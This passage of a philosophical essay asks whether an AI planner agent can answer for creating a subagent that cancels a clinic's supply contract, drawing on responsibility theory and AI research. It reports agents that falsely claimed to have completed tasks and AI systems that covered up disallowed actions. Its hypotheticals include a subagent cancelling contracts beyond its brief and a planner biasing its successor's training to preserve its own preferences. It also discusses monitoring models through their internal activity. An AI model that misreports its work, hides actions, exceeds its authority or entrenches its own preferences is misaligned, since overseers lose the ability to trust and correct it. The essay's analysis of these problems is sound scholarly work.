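Other researchers are working on descriptions that are easier to check. Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trains a model to write example texts that produce a given pattern of activity in the model being studied. Anyone with access to the studied model can check a text by running it through that model and seeing whether the pattern appears. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe preliminary work on a better way to identify the concepts a model uses partway through its reasoning. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising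 Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, describe a model's computation in words at each step of its written reasoning, and use these descriptions to detect where the written reasoning differs from the computation.

In the December update on Anthropic's research, Lindsey says that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that turn internal activity into text, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. These tools are probably also better at showing what a model had in mind than how it justified its action. If a description of the planner's activations mentioned the clinic, the planner might have been treating the clinic's needs as a reason against the cancellation, or only reading the clinic's name.

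### False reports and missed facts

Even an agent's report of what it did can be false. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents email accounts, long-term memory and control of their own virtual computers. Twenty researchers spent two weeks using the agents and trying to make them fail. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. For example, agents reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible.

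Shapira and colleagues chose eleven cases to illustrate what can go wrong, so the study doesn't show how often agents make false reports. It does show that the hospital group should check the planner's account of what happened against records the planner didn't write. Some false reports may also be deliberate, since Lindsey mentions attempts by Claude and other AI systems to cover up disallowed actions.

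An agent can give its own reasons only if it treats some considerations as reasons, which Tollon denied that AI systems could do. Work by Daniel Kilov and colleagues in 2025 bears on how well models do this in moral cases. The models did well when a case set out the morally relevant facts. They did worse when they had to pick those facts out from many irrelevant details, and several of them did worse than people.

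The planner had the harder kind of task. The records may have mentioned the clinic in one line among hundreds of contracts, with nothing to mark the line as morally important. Missing it wouldn't prove that the planner couldn't see the clinic's needs as a reason, since Shoemaker requires a capacity, which an agent may fail to use. But an impressive discussion of the clinic after the manager's complaint is weak evidence that the planner had this capacity while it was working through the records, because her letter had already drawn its attention to the clinic.

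### Humans also invent reasons

People are often wrong about their reasons too. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites experiments that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, in which people confidently explained their choices with reasons that demonstrably hadn't caused them. In one, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. They said they chose it for its quality, and almost none thought its position could have mattered.

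In the choice-blindness experiments that Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published in 2005, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had picked it. Most didn't notice the switch, and many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The result is similar to Lindsey's experiment with "bread", though Lindsey had to change the model's internal state to get it to accept the word.

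Nobody concludes from these experiments that the shoppers can't be answerable for anything. But the comparison between people and AI agents is limited, because the experiments involve trivial choices and hidden influences, and people can probably explain their reasons more reliably when they have thought a decision over. For example, a nurse who switches a patient's medicine after an hour's discussion can usually say what persuaded her. The tests on models are also artificial, and nobody has established how accurately an agent like the planner reports its reasons for ordinary delegation.

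People also have evidence about one another that they may lack for an AI agent. The nurse's colleagues know her habits, heard some of the discussion and can notice when her story changes. She has to keep working with them, which gives her a reason to be careful about what she says. The hospital group would have to get comparable evidence from the planner's records and from experiments. In some ways the group is better placed than the nurse's colleagues, because it can run the planner again on the same task with one fact changed.

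### Does unreliable self-report defeat answerability?

Whether inaccurate self-reports make an agent less answerable depends on the theory of answerability. Shoemaker requires an ability to weigh reasons, not to describe them well, and Smith thinks people can be answerable even when they have forgotten their reasons. On both views, a false account of a decision is a poor answer, but it doesn't show that the agent isn't answerable for the decision.

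The reports matter more for Gardner's basic responsibility, which is an ability to offer justifications and excuses. An agent whose explanations were never connected to what it did would seem to lack this ability, however well it wrote. But the evidence doesn't suggest that current models are like this. Most of the models in Young's study usually acknowledged the hint, and those in Plunkett's study reported their weights far better than chance. Gardner also doesn't require the justifications or excuses to be good ones.

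An agent's answers can be useful even though it may be wrong about itself without knowing it. Courts face much the same problem with witnesses, and deal with it by looking for other evidence. Testimony reflects what happened often enough to be worth testing. If further research found that agents' accounts of their delegation decisions were no better than an outsider's guess, there would be little point in asking for them. The agent might still be answerable in Shoemaker's sense, but investigators would have to find its reasons some other way.

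Inaccurate reports are a much more serious problem if they arise because the agent has no reasons. Suppose that on Monday the planner defends the $10,000 limit by citing the cost of asking humans, on Tuesday the need for speed, and on Wednesday industry practice. It may have had all three reasons, or it may be composing whatever defence suits the wording of the question. If it would have made the same decision whatever the cost, the need for speed or industry practice, it didn't act on any of these reasons. The manager would then have learned nothing about its judgement from its answers.

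### Testing the planner's account

Suppose the planner tells the manager that it let the buyer act alone because asking a human about hundreds of small contracts would have cost more than it saved. The hospital group can first check the reasoning the planner wrote before creating the buyer. The planner's account is more credible if that reasoning compares the cost of asking with the likely savings than if the comparison appears only after the complaint. But the planted-hint experiments suggest that the written reasoning might leave out something that mattered more, such as a note that the previous purchasing agent had used the same limit.

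The group can then rerun the task with changes. It could cut the number of contracts from hundreds to five, so that asking about each would take almost no effort, or it could remove the note about the previous agent. It would need to run each version several times, since a model's decisions can vary from run to run. If the planner grants the same powers in 18 of 20 runs with hundreds of contracts and 17 of 20 with five, the effort of asking probably made little difference. If the figure falls to 4 of 20 without the note, the planner was mostly copying its predecessor and made up the justification it gave the manager afterwards.

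The planner might also claim that it considered outside organisations and judged the risk to them to be small. That would directly answer why it let the buyer act alone instead of making it ask first. This claim most needs checking, because a careful agent would say the same thing and the planner has read the manager's letter. The group can check whether any record the planner opened contained the clinic's name. If the planner restricts the buyer when the records carry a clear warning about the clinic, then it can treat harm to outsiders as a reason, though it may not have done so when it created the buyer.

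The timing of the question also matters, because the planner's session has probably ended by the time the manager writes. If the hospital group reloads the complete transcript, the same model will process the same text with much the same internal activity, so its reply can still depend on what drove the decision. If the group has kept only a summary, the planner will have to interpret the record much as an outside investigator would, though it could still write "I decided."

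In the variant where the planner helps train its replacement, it gives thousands of scores instead of making a single decision that it could be asked about. The hospital group could use these scores to estimate how much the planner valued savings, delivery times and harm to other organisations, much as Plunkett and colleagues estimated their models' weights from choices. It could then ask the planner how much weight it had given each one. If the planner said that it had cared a great deal about other organisations, but its scores hardly changed when a purchase would have harmed one, the group should rely on the scores rather than the planner's account.

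## Giving reasons for creating an agent

The planner created the buyer but didn't cancel the glove contract. The manager's question about creating the buyer is easier than her question about the cancellation, because the planner only has to justify something it did itself. Similarly, a restaurant owner who hires a reckless driver can explain why she hired him, regardless of who should answer for the crash.

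The planner had plenty of alternatives to weigh. Instead of creating the buyer as it did, it could have:

- compared the prices itself, in batches small enough for its context window
- asked someone on the purchasing staff to deal with the contracts
- written a tighter brief, for example one that told the buyer to negotiate prices but leave every delivery in place
- given the buyer fewer powers, so that it could find cheaper offers but not accept them.

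If the planner could see something in favour of these alternatives, it meets even Shoemaker's narrow definition of answerability, though perhaps for only part of the decision. A planner that can compare its own time with a subagent's, but can't see a risk to outsiders as a reason, would be answerable for delegating the work but not for exposing the clinic to the buyer's mistakes. The planner also may not have chosen all of the buyer's features. If the group's developers fixed the tools for each type of subagent, the manager can ask the planner why it picked that type, but she would have to ask the developers why that type could cancel contracts.

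### What a full answer would contain

A full answer would explain why the work needed another agent, why that agent had these aims and powers, and what counted against creating it. The reasons against are the easiest part to leave out. Suppose the hospital group has 400 contracts worth less than $10,000 each, and the planner writes to the manager:

> "I created the buyer because delegation is an efficient way to handle many contracts. I gave it a financial limit to manage risk. I take the effect on your clinic very seriously."

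All of this may be true, but it would fit almost any subagent and any task. It mentions no alternative, so the manager can't tell what the planner compared delegation with. "Manage risk" also conceals whose risk the planner had in mind, which was the hospital group's and not the clinic's. A better answer would be:

> "Reading 400 contracts would have filled my context window, and working in batches would have taken three days instead of one. I told the buyer to lower prices because the group wanted to save 8 percent. I let it act alone below $10,000 because staff would have needed about five minutes per contract, or 33 hours in all. The main risk I saw was that the buyer might make a bad deal, and the limit capped that loss. I didn't consider whether anyone outside the group depended on the contracts. I also let the buyer cancel contracts, which it didn't need to do to lower prices. It cancelled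 12. Staff could have checked those in an hour, and I had no good reason not to require that."

The planner's answer is good even though its decision was poor, because the manager learns what the planner weighed and what it missed, and she can argue with it. She might notice that the figure of 33 hours compares asking about every contract with asking about none. Almost any grant of power looks reasonable next to a bad enough alternative, so it matters whether the planner also considered the options in between.

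A planner that had decided well could say that it searched the delivery addresses for outside organisations, found two, and kept those contracts away from the buyer. If the clinic was missing from the records, that answer would justify the planner's decision even though the clinic lost its gloves. In either case, the group would need to check the planner's answer.

Most subagents don't need this much explanation. If a subagent can only read files, it is probably enough for the agent that created it to say, "It kept forty documents out of my context and couldn't change anything."

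### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) listed starting subagents as a high-risk activity, along with hacking and deception, and prohibited it unless a model's instructions explicitly authorised it. A model that delegated work had to make sure that its subagents, and any subagents they started, kept to the limits it had agreed with the user and obeyed any request to stop.

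OpenAI also counted delegation as a side effect, because a subagent may have side effects of its own. It told models to keep side effects to a minimum and to favour approaches that cause little disruption to users and other people. The clinic's manager is one of those other people, so under these rules the planner would have had a reason to withhold the power to cancel, even if nobody at the hospital group had mentioned clinics.

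The manager wants to know why the planner thought creating the buyer was a good idea. Authorisation would have shown only that the planner was allowed to create it. OpenAI recommended a structured record of an agent's limits, with entries such as permitted tools, maximum cost and latest finishing time. Such a record would show exactly what the buyer could do, but not why the planner chose those powers over narrower ones.

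OpenAI published a revised Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that models should now not use delegation to get round a restriction. For example, a planner that isn't allowed to cancel contracts shouldn't start a buyer agent to cancel them. A new section on human oversight requires models to make their actions legible to people, to support correction and shutdown, and to flag signs of misalignment and any disagreement with decisions. However, users can now override the rule on side effects, which they couldn't do before. Mowshowitz regrets this change, though it may make little practical difference.

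KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes an example from the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks before paying when the bank details have changed. The planner could have given the buyer a similar rule for cancellations. KIberblick also reports that models should answer fully and accurately when users ask how the models used information from earlier conversations, files or tools.

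A model could make its actions legible just by keeping a good log. But when it flags a disagreement, it states a judgement, and a reader can reasonably ask for the reasons behind it. So OpenAI now wants something close to justifying reasons from its models, at least in some situations.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets out how Claude should behave and why. Anthropic treats it as the final authority, and wants any other training or instruction given to Claude to be consistent with both its letter and its spirit. If the planner and the buyer both run on Claude, the planner's brief is presumably such an instruction. Practice tasks that one Claude model writes for the next are presumably such training. If so, a creator would have to be able to show that its brief or training data is consistent with the constitution, and couldn't just point to the money it saved.

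None of these requirements depends on whether a model can merit resentment. In 2025 OpenAI wanted legibility so that authorised people could monitor a model and intervene. Anthropic says that publishing its constitution lets people tell which of Claude's behaviours are intended. An engineer could want both from a system she thought incapable of moral wrongdoing. The requirements also don't show that the models are answerable in Shoemaker's sense, because a company can demand a record of decisions from software that doesn't weigh reasons. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the Model Spec describes.

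### When the software creates the agent

Suppose the group's purchasing software starts a subagent whenever a task involves more than 50 contracts. When the planner opens the list of 400 contracts, the software creates the buyer with a standard brief and standard powers. The planner didn't decide to create the buyer, so it would be a mistake to ask the planner for its reasons. The manager should ask whoever set the threshold and wrote the defaults. Similarly, the lead agent in the work on Fermat's Last Theorem could explain how it divided up the proof, but not why it had 999 other agents, because it hadn't created them.

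The planner may still have had choices to make. If the software starts the buyer but the planner writes the brief, the manager can ask the planner about the brief. If the planner could have shut the buyer down, she can ask why it didn't.

The planner might also have known about the threshold and opened all 400 contracts at once to get a subagent. In that case it created the buyer by choice, much as a woman turns on a light by choice if she steps in front of a motion sensor to get some light, but not if she sets off the sensor on her way to the bins.

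### When a person orders it

Now suppose the group's purchasing director tells the planner to start a subagent for the small contracts and let it act alone below $10,000. When the manager asks why, the planner says it was told to. That answer explains why the subagent exists, but it justifies creating the subagent only if deferring to the director was reasonable.

Deferring is often reasonable. A nurse can usually give the dose a doctor prescribed without working out the right dose, because the doctor has the authority to decide and probably knows more about the treatment. She can't do this if the doctor prescribed ten times the normal amount. This fits Raz's view that a duty excludes some of the reasons against acting. The director's order may have entitled the planner to ignore its own view that working in batches would be tidier. It is much harder to believe that the order also entitled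 the planner to ignore a line about the clinic that the planner had read and the director hadn't.

OpenAI argues for deference more generally in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, saying that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be ruling on very broad moral questions. This is a fairly good reason for the planner to follow an order it would not have given, but not a reason to keep quiet about its objections. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec compared the model to a conscientious employee, who may push back politely but respects the user's final decision.

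The director has to justify the decision, but the planner still has to explain why it carried out the order without objecting. It could answer well by saying, "I told the director that the contract also supplied your clinic, and she said you had another supplier." Even if the director was wrong, the planner had raised the problem with someone who could check.

An order also rarely specifies everything. If the director had said only "use a subagent for the small contracts", the planner would have chosen the subagent's brief and powers itself, and "I was told to" wouldn't even explain those choices.

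If the planner would start any agent that a person in authority asked for, and couldn't see anything as a reason against doing so, then it never judged that it should obey. Asking it to justify its obedience would therefore be pointless, though the manager could still learn something from the director, or from the developers who made the planner so compliant.

### When the planner never considered the alternatives

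Perhaps the planner delegated without considering any alternative, even though nobody ordered it to and no software did it automatically. Its training rewarded delegation, and its written reasoning goes straight from the list of contracts to the buyer's brief.

The planner is still answerable for its reasons if it was able to weigh the alternatives but didn't. "It didn't occur to me" is then an honest answer, and how bad it is depends on what was at stake. Nobody considers every alternative to everything they do, and it makes sense for an agent to start a read-only search without much reflection. Creating the buyer called for more reflection because the buyer's limit applied to each contract separately, so across 400 contracts it could have altered or ended arrangements worth nearly $4 million without asking anyone.

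The planner might add that nobody told it to consider other options. This is a weak defence for a model that is supposed to use judgement. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it aims for models that can judge well in situations their instructions don't cover.

The planner may have been unable to consider the alternatives, and the hospital group can test for this. It could give the planner a single contract, which would take less effort to read than to delegate, and remind it that it may do the work itself. If the planner still creates a subagent, and does so again after someone points out the waste, its delegation is probably a fixed tendency rather than a judgement. The manager would then have to take her question to the developers.

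### Reasons for shaping a successor

The buyer's brief covered one task, but when the planner helps to train its replacement, it influences what the new model will value in tasks nobody has thought of yet. It therefore has to explain why the replacement should give savings as much weight as it does, relative to reliable deliveries or harm to other organisations. The planner also had different alternatives in this case, since it could have scored the attempts by another standard or asked people at the hospital group to set the standard.

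Asking the planner to justify one score at a time can be misleading. Suppose it scores 5,000 attempts and gives high scores to 300 that save money by disrupting an outside organisation. It might have a passable defence of each of those scores, because the savings were real, the disruption was small and the task mentioned only cost. But training on all 300 teaches the new model that disrupting outsiders doesn't matter. The manager should ask why the planner never lowered a score for disruption. The planner may never have made a decision about the pattern, even if it thought carefully about every score.

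The case against carelessness is also stronger when an agent shapes its successor than when it creates a subagent. The hospital group can stop the buyer and repair what one subagent did in a few days. A preference trained into the replacement could affect every purchase until someone notices it and pays for retraining. The planner therefore has a strong reason to show people some examples of its scoring before it continues. If the developers wrote the scoring rule and the planner only applied it, the developers owe most of the explanation, just as the director does after giving an order.

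OpenAI's 2025 rules barred models from pursuing goals of their own, such as self-preservation, so they would have excluded preserving a model's own preferences as a reason for creating an agent. A planner that gave high marks to attempts resembling its own, so that its preferences would outlast it, would have broken this rule even if those preferences were harmless.

### The comparison with having children

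People already think that having a child requires good reasons. In *Protecting the Unconceived*, Peters quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that causing a human being to exist is "one of the most responsible actions in the range of human life". Mill thought it was a crime against the child to give it life without at least an ordinary chance of a desirable existence.

In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm*, Shiffrin (1999) argues that creating someone must be justified to that person, even if their life is good overall. She discusses the mostly unsuccessful lawsuits in which a child, typically disabled, seeks damages for the burdens of having been created.

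To show that a benefit doesn't always excuse a harm, Shiffrin imagines a rich man who drops gold from the air as a gift to people on another island. A piece breaks someone's arm. The injured man is better off overall, but he never agreed to the risk, and he can reasonably complain. It would be different if a rescuer had broken his arm while saving his life, because the rescuer would have prevented a greater harm. Parents don't save their child from anything by conceiving it, since a child who is never conceived suffers nothing. They give the child benefits and burdens together, without consent. Shiffrin doesn't conclude that having children is always wrong, but she thinks it never concerns only the parents.

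A common objection is that the child has nothing to compare her life with. McMahan points out in *Compensation for Wrongful Life* that if the parents had conceived at another time, a different egg and sperm would have produced a different child, so it is hard for a child to say that waiting would have been better for her. Steinbock and McClamrock (1994), in *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?*, accept that a child can rarely show that existence itself has harmed her, and appeal instead to a principle of parental responsibility.

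This principle is the easiest part of the debate to apply to the planner. Someone who creates an agent becomes responsible for equipping it properly, and can fail in that responsibility even if the agent has no complaint. McMahan's problem doesn't arise for the clinic's manager either, because she existed before the buyer did. She would have had her gloves if the planner had written a better brief, even if that brief had produced a different buyer.

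The comparison with parents is poor in other ways. Shiffrin's argument is about burdens, and the buyer may not experience any. Unlike parents, the planner writes the buyer's aims and decides which contracts the buyer may cancel, so it has more to explain than they do. And nobody can ask a child anything before she exists or for some years afterwards, but the buyer can read its brief and object before it does any work. For example, it could have asked the planner whether lowering the price included cancelling contracts.

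Whether the planner owes its reasons to the buyer depends largely on whether the buyer has interests. If existing or working can be bad for the buyer, Shiffrin's argument applies, and the planner should be able to say why the work justified that harm. The case would probably be stronger for a successor, which may run for months, than for a subagent that exists for ten minutes. The planner may also owe its reasons on R. A. Duff's view, under which those who call someone to answer must be ready to answer in turn. A planner that asks the buyer to justify the cancellation should then be ready to justify the brief to the buyer. This would apply only if the planner is calling the buyer to answer, not just collecting information about what went wrong.

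Even if the buyer has no interests, the planner may have good reason to explain itself, though it would owe the explanation to the hospital group and the clinic. Anthropic intends its constitution to give Claude the understanding it needs to act well, and a subagent can use reasons in the same way. If the planner had written in the brief that the group wanted lower prices so that it could treat more patients, the buyer would have had some grounds for doubting that it should save $6,000 by leaving another clinic's patients without gloves.

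## Answering for what the created agent does

The clinic's manager might accept the planner's reasons for creating the buyer and still want someone to answer for the cancellation. There is a simple argument that the planner can't be the one to do it:

1. An agent is answerable only for what reflects its own judgement.
2. The cancellation reflected the buyer's judgement and not the planner's.
3. So the planner is not answerable for the cancellation.

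The first premise is close to the standard view. Shoemaker ties answerability to the quality of an agent's judgement, and Smith and Scanlon hold similar views. The second premise seems accurate, since the planner never considered the glove contract and the buyer chose to cancel it.

The argument also seems right about many ordinary cases. A teacher who writes a reference for a former pupil can explain why she wrote it, but she doesn't have to justify what he does in the job. The planner had much more influence over the buyer than the teacher has over the pupil, though, because it chose the buyer's aim and powers.

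### Tracing the harm back to the brief

People are sometimes responsible for things they couldn't control at the time. A drunk driver may be unable to brake quickly enough, but he chose to drink and then drive. Elinor Mason, in *Pitfalls of Being in the World*, calls this *derivative responsibility*, because it traces back to an earlier act that the person controlled and which foreseeably led to the later one. Similarly, the planner could perhaps have foreseen that an agent told to cut every price and given the power to cancel would cancel something somebody needed.

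But if the manager then asks the planner to justify the cancellation, it can only give its reasons for the buyer's brief and powers. The harm gives her a stronger claim to hear those reasons, but they aren't reasons to cancel the contract rather than keep it. Tracing therefore replaces her question about the cancellation with one about creating the buyer.

Tracing also helps little if the planner wrote an excellent brief. If the planner had forbidden the buyer to touch shared contracts and had no reason to expect disobedience, there would be no bad decision to trace the harm to. The planner could show the manager the brief and would have nothing more to answer for, as the argument originally concluded.

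Mason mentions an alternative from the philosopher Holly Smith: describing the act more fully so that it includes the earlier conduct. The drunk driver's act would then begin with the drinking. This works fairly well for him because he did every part of it. A fuller description of the planner's act, such as "cutting costs by means of a subagent", would have to include a decision the buyer made, and according to the argument, that decision was not the planner's.

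### When the buyer carries out the brief

Suppose the brief had told the buyer to cancel every contract that the group's own wards hadn't used for six months. The buyer finds that the glove contract fits this description and cancels it. The planner can now answer the manager's question directly: it thought unused contracts wasted money and that nobody would miss them. It judged a type of contract, not this particular one, but that seems to be enough to make it answerable for the cancellation. Similarly, a head nurse who tells the porters to throw away all opened bottles has to justify the loss of a bottle she never saw.

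The buyer might be answerable too, like a porter who should have asked before throwing away a patient's only insulin. One act can carry out two agents' judgements, so the buyer's judgement doesn't show that the planner made none.

In the original case, however, the buyer departed from its brief by ending a contract instead of lowering its price. The planner had given the buyer the power to cancel, but allowing something is different from judging that it should happen. The buyer could still have been carrying out a more general judgement that only price mattered, but only if the planner had judged that outside organisations didn't matter. The planner may instead have left them out of the brief because it assumed the buyer would be careful, or because it never thought of them.

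An agent can depart from its instructions much more clearly than this. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) describes a planning agent that asked a web-browsing agent to find 24-hour self-service printing in a particular area. The browsing agent ignored the self-service requirement and returned an unsuitable result. Similarly, if the planner had told the buyer to leave every delivery in place and the buyer had cancelled the gloves anyway, the cancellation would have gone against the planner's judgement.

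Shoemaker's own test is easier to meet than the argument suggests. According to Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Shoemaker thinks a harmful outcome can reflect an agent's judgement if the agent still endorses its reason for acting, or if it makes sense for the agent to look back at how it decided and change something to prevent a repeat. A planner that wrote a careless brief could therefore be answerable for the clinic's loss, because it has an obvious change to make, but one that wrote an excellent brief might have nothing to change.

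The planner could also become answerable later, if it decided to leave the glove contract cancelled after learning that the buyer had cancelled it. The clinic's continuing lack of gloves would then reflect the planner's judgement as well as the buyer's.

### Kiener and the lorry driver

Maximilian Kiener rejects the first premise. His main example is the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Williams used the case to illustrate *agent-regret*, the sorrow of someone who wishes their own actions hadn't contributed to what happened. A bystander could be just as sad about the child's death but wouldn't feel this regret.

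Kiener thinks the driver must answer for the death. In his theory of *strict answerability*, it is enough that a person meets two conditions:

- *The causation clause.* The person caused the harm or contributed to it.
- *The obligation clause.* The person already had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

The lorry driver meets both, because he hit the child and because everyone who drives has a duty to guard against hitting people. He fulfilled that duty as well as anyone could, but he still meets both clauses because neither requires fault. The child's parents can therefore demand that he explain what happened, describe the care he took and acknowledge his part in it. It may be enough for him to say that he did his best and couldn't have prevented it. They are entitled to hear this from him even if they already know it.

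Shoemaker, by contrast, thinks the driver isn't answerable, because he endorses no reason for hitting the child and has no grounds for driving differently in future. Part of this disagreement is about what "answerable" means. Shoemaker asks whether the death reflects how well the driver judges, while Kiener also asks whether the driver owes the parents an answer. The driver could owe them an answer even if the death doesn't reflect how well he judges. The first premise would then be true of answerability in Shoemaker's sense but false of what people owe to those they harm.

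Strict answerability is much less burdensome than strict liability in law. A company that is strictly liable for polluting a river can't escape liability by proving that it took every precaution. The lorry driver can avoid blame and punishment with that kind of proof, but he still has to give the parents an answer.

### Why the driver might owe an answer

Kiener's argument starts from John Gardner's claim that a reason "does not evaporate" when someone fails to meet it. If a father has a reason to take his children to the beach today but doesn't, it becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow, making it up to them in some other way or at least apologising. This is true even if he was right not to go, perhaps because he had to drive a neighbour to hospital.

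The lorry driver took every reasonable precaution, but this didn't prevent the death. Kiener thinks the next best thing the driver can do is answer the parents. By answering, he recognises that the accident has connected him to them and that they have a right to ask. Dismissing the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him, a response the philosopher Susan Wolf calls "appalling", would in Kiener's view disrespect the parents and so harm them further.

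Kiener presents this as the best explanation of such cases, not as conclusive proof. One difficulty is that Gardner's claim is about unmet reasons, and the driver met his duty of care. The argument might work better starting from the driver's reason not to hit anyone, which he failed to meet despite driving carefully.

A more serious difficulty is that ordinary decency could explain much of what Kiener describes. Perhaps the driver should speak to the parents because they are suffering and he can help, even if he doesn't have to answer for anything. Kiener could reply that a kind neighbour can't take his place, because the parents want to hear from the driver in particular. This seems right, but it may show only that the driver has a special duty to acknowledge what happened.

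In *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024), Kiener also responds to the objection that strict answerability is a contradiction in terms. The objection has some force, because answering for something usually means justifying it, and nobody can justify an accident. But the driver can justify how he drove and acknowledge that he killed the child. Part of his answer will be an account of earlier decisions, as it would be with tracing, but the parents can demand this account because of the death itself, even if they don't suspect that he was careless.

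Strict answerability is the central idea of Kiener's book *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence* (2025), which also draws on parts of criminal law where defendants must prove something about their own conduct. The comparison is helpful for the planner because it is much better placed than the manager to show what care it took.

### Did the planner cause the cancellation?

In an example from Kiener, a self-driving car crashes in fog. Carol designed its software to speed up when the road looks clear, and the software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener thinks Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash. The size of a person's contribution may affect how strong their duty to answer is, but not whether they are answerable.

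By this standard, the planner meets the causation clause because it created the buyer and gave it the power to cancel. In the variant where the planner helps train its replacement, the planner's scores contributed to the new model's preference for savings, even though researchers and other models also contributed.

The buyer's choice might still break the causal link. The example of Carol and Dan doesn't settle this, since nobody in it decides to crash the car. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife doesn't usually count as having caused a stabbing, because the customer decided to commit it. But the shopkeeper gave the customer only the means, whereas the planner gave the buyer both the power to cancel contracts and an aim that cancelling them would serve. The planner is more like an employer whose employee makes a bad decision on the job, and few people would say that the employee's decision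 makes the employer causally irrelevant.

The link is weaker if the buyer ignored a clear prohibition, and weaker still if a rival supplier tricked it into cancelling. On Kiener's view the planner would probably still be a contributor, because the buyer would not have existed without it. Anyone who finds this too demanding could count a creator as a contributor only if it made the harm more likely, and a planner that wrote an excellent brief may not have done so.

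The buyer may also be too simple to make judgements. Its choice would then be less likely to break the causal link, but the second premise would be false as well, because the cancellation wouldn't reflect any judgement by the buyer. The planner would have used a badly designed tool, and the manager could ask why the planner chose it.

### Could the planner have a duty to guard against the harm?

The duties Kiener describes depend on people's roles. Software engineers must build in safeguards, for example, and the owners of self-driving cars must stay alert. The duties also concern particular kinds of harm. Losing supplies is a normal risk of cutting purchasing costs, so anyone in charge of the cuts should guard against it. If the buyer had damaged the clinic's heating, it would be much less clear that preventing this was part of a purchasing agent's role.

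Kiener's examples involve only humans. An AI agent could have such a duty only if it could recognise the risk and do something about it. The planner might be able to do both, by noticing that outsiders depended on some contracts and keeping the buyer away from them. If it can't treat harm to outsiders as a reason to act differently, it can't have a duty to guard against that harm, although the hospital group still can.

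These abilities may not be enough, even if the hospital group also made guarding against interrupted supplies part of the planner's job. If only agents that can be blameworthy have moral duties, as Darwall's view implies, an agent that can never be blameworthy can't meet the obligation clause. Strict answerability doesn't require fault on a particular occasion, but that doesn't show that an agent incapable of fault can have duties.

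Extending Kiener's argument to AI agents also raises a problem. The lorry driver's silence would insult the parents by suggesting that he didn't care about their child. The planner's silence might frustrate the manager just as much, but it would insult her only if the planner could have shown her some regard. Gardner's claim about unmet reasons could still apply to a planner that acts on reasons, since its reason to protect the clinic's supplies would become a reason to restore them and explain what happened.

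The hospital group meets both clauses more clearly than the planner does. It set the planner to work, and it had a duty not to cut off a clinic that relied on its contracts. If the group ignored the manager's letter, it would also be insulting her.

### Undertaking to answer

Kiener thinks AI produces *responsibility abundance* rather than a shortage. When a system causes harm, so many people may be answerable that nobody could question them all, and it would be arbitrary to pick out a few. One solution is for someone to volunteer to take responsibility. In Kiener's 2024 account, doing so gives others permission to hold that person answerable, so it is no longer unfair to single them out.

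David Enoch (2011), in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency*, makes the bolder claim that people can become responsible for something by taking responsibility for it. They are already responsible for their own actions, and nobody today could become responsible for Thomas Jefferson's ownership of slaves this way. But Enoch thinks people can become responsible for things at the edge of their agency, such as their country's actions, their young children's behaviour or the uncontrolled consequences of what they do, and that they sometimes have a moral duty to take responsibility for them. So he can say that the lorry driver isn't responsible for the death but ought to take responsibility for it.

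Kiener compares taking responsibility to making a promise. A promise gives the other person a claim they can insist on or waive, and he argues that people who have been harmed have an interest in a similar claim to an answer. In his view, only people who took part in developing or using the AI system that did the harm can take responsibility in this way, because an offer from a complete stranger could seem irrelevant or even insulting.

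The buyer's cancellation seems close enough to the planner's own agency for the planner to take responsibility for it, if the planner has this power at all. Mason doubts that Enoch describes anything more than accepting liability, for example by agreeing to repair the damage. She thinks taking responsibility in a fuller sense depends on how far a person's sense of self extends. She imagines a father who has done everything he can for his depressed child and his depressed brother. He has no more control over his child's depression than over his brother's, but she thinks a good parent would still feel something like responsibility for the child's.

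Mason also warns that people can take too much responsibility. If a mother says she is responsible for everything her children do, the right response is usually to persuade her that she isn't. An AI agent could make a similar mistake. If a default setting had given the buyer its powers, a planner that apologised for choosing them would mislead the manager, and might help the people who set the default avoid her questions.

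The planner may not have a lasting sense of itself as the buyer's creator, especially if its session ends when it reads the savings report. It could still do some of what people do when they take responsibility. *Moral Entanglement*, a paper on responsibility for what others do, distinguishes between accepting fault, assuming obligations and fulfilling them. A planner whose brief was excellent has no fault to accept, but it could agree to find out why the buyer cancelled the deliveries and to restore them.

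The hospital group could let the planner create subagents only if the planner first agreed to review every cancellation and explain any that harmed someone. The group would also have to give the planner access to the records and the power to reinstate contracts. This agreement would be more useful than a statement such as "I take full responsibility", which would achieve very little because a language model can write it without being able to do anything about the gloves.

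Even then, the obligation might belong to the group. When a shop assistant promises a customer a refund, the shop owes the money. The planner could similarly be making a promise on the group's behalf, which would work even if an AI agent can't bind itself by a promise. The group would then owe the manager an answer, and the planner's job would be to help provide it.

### Finding which agent caused a failure

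Whoever answers for the cancellation has to find out how it happened. Researchers call this task *failure attribution*. When a job done by several AI agents fails, they use its record to try to identify the responsible agent and the step where it went wrong.

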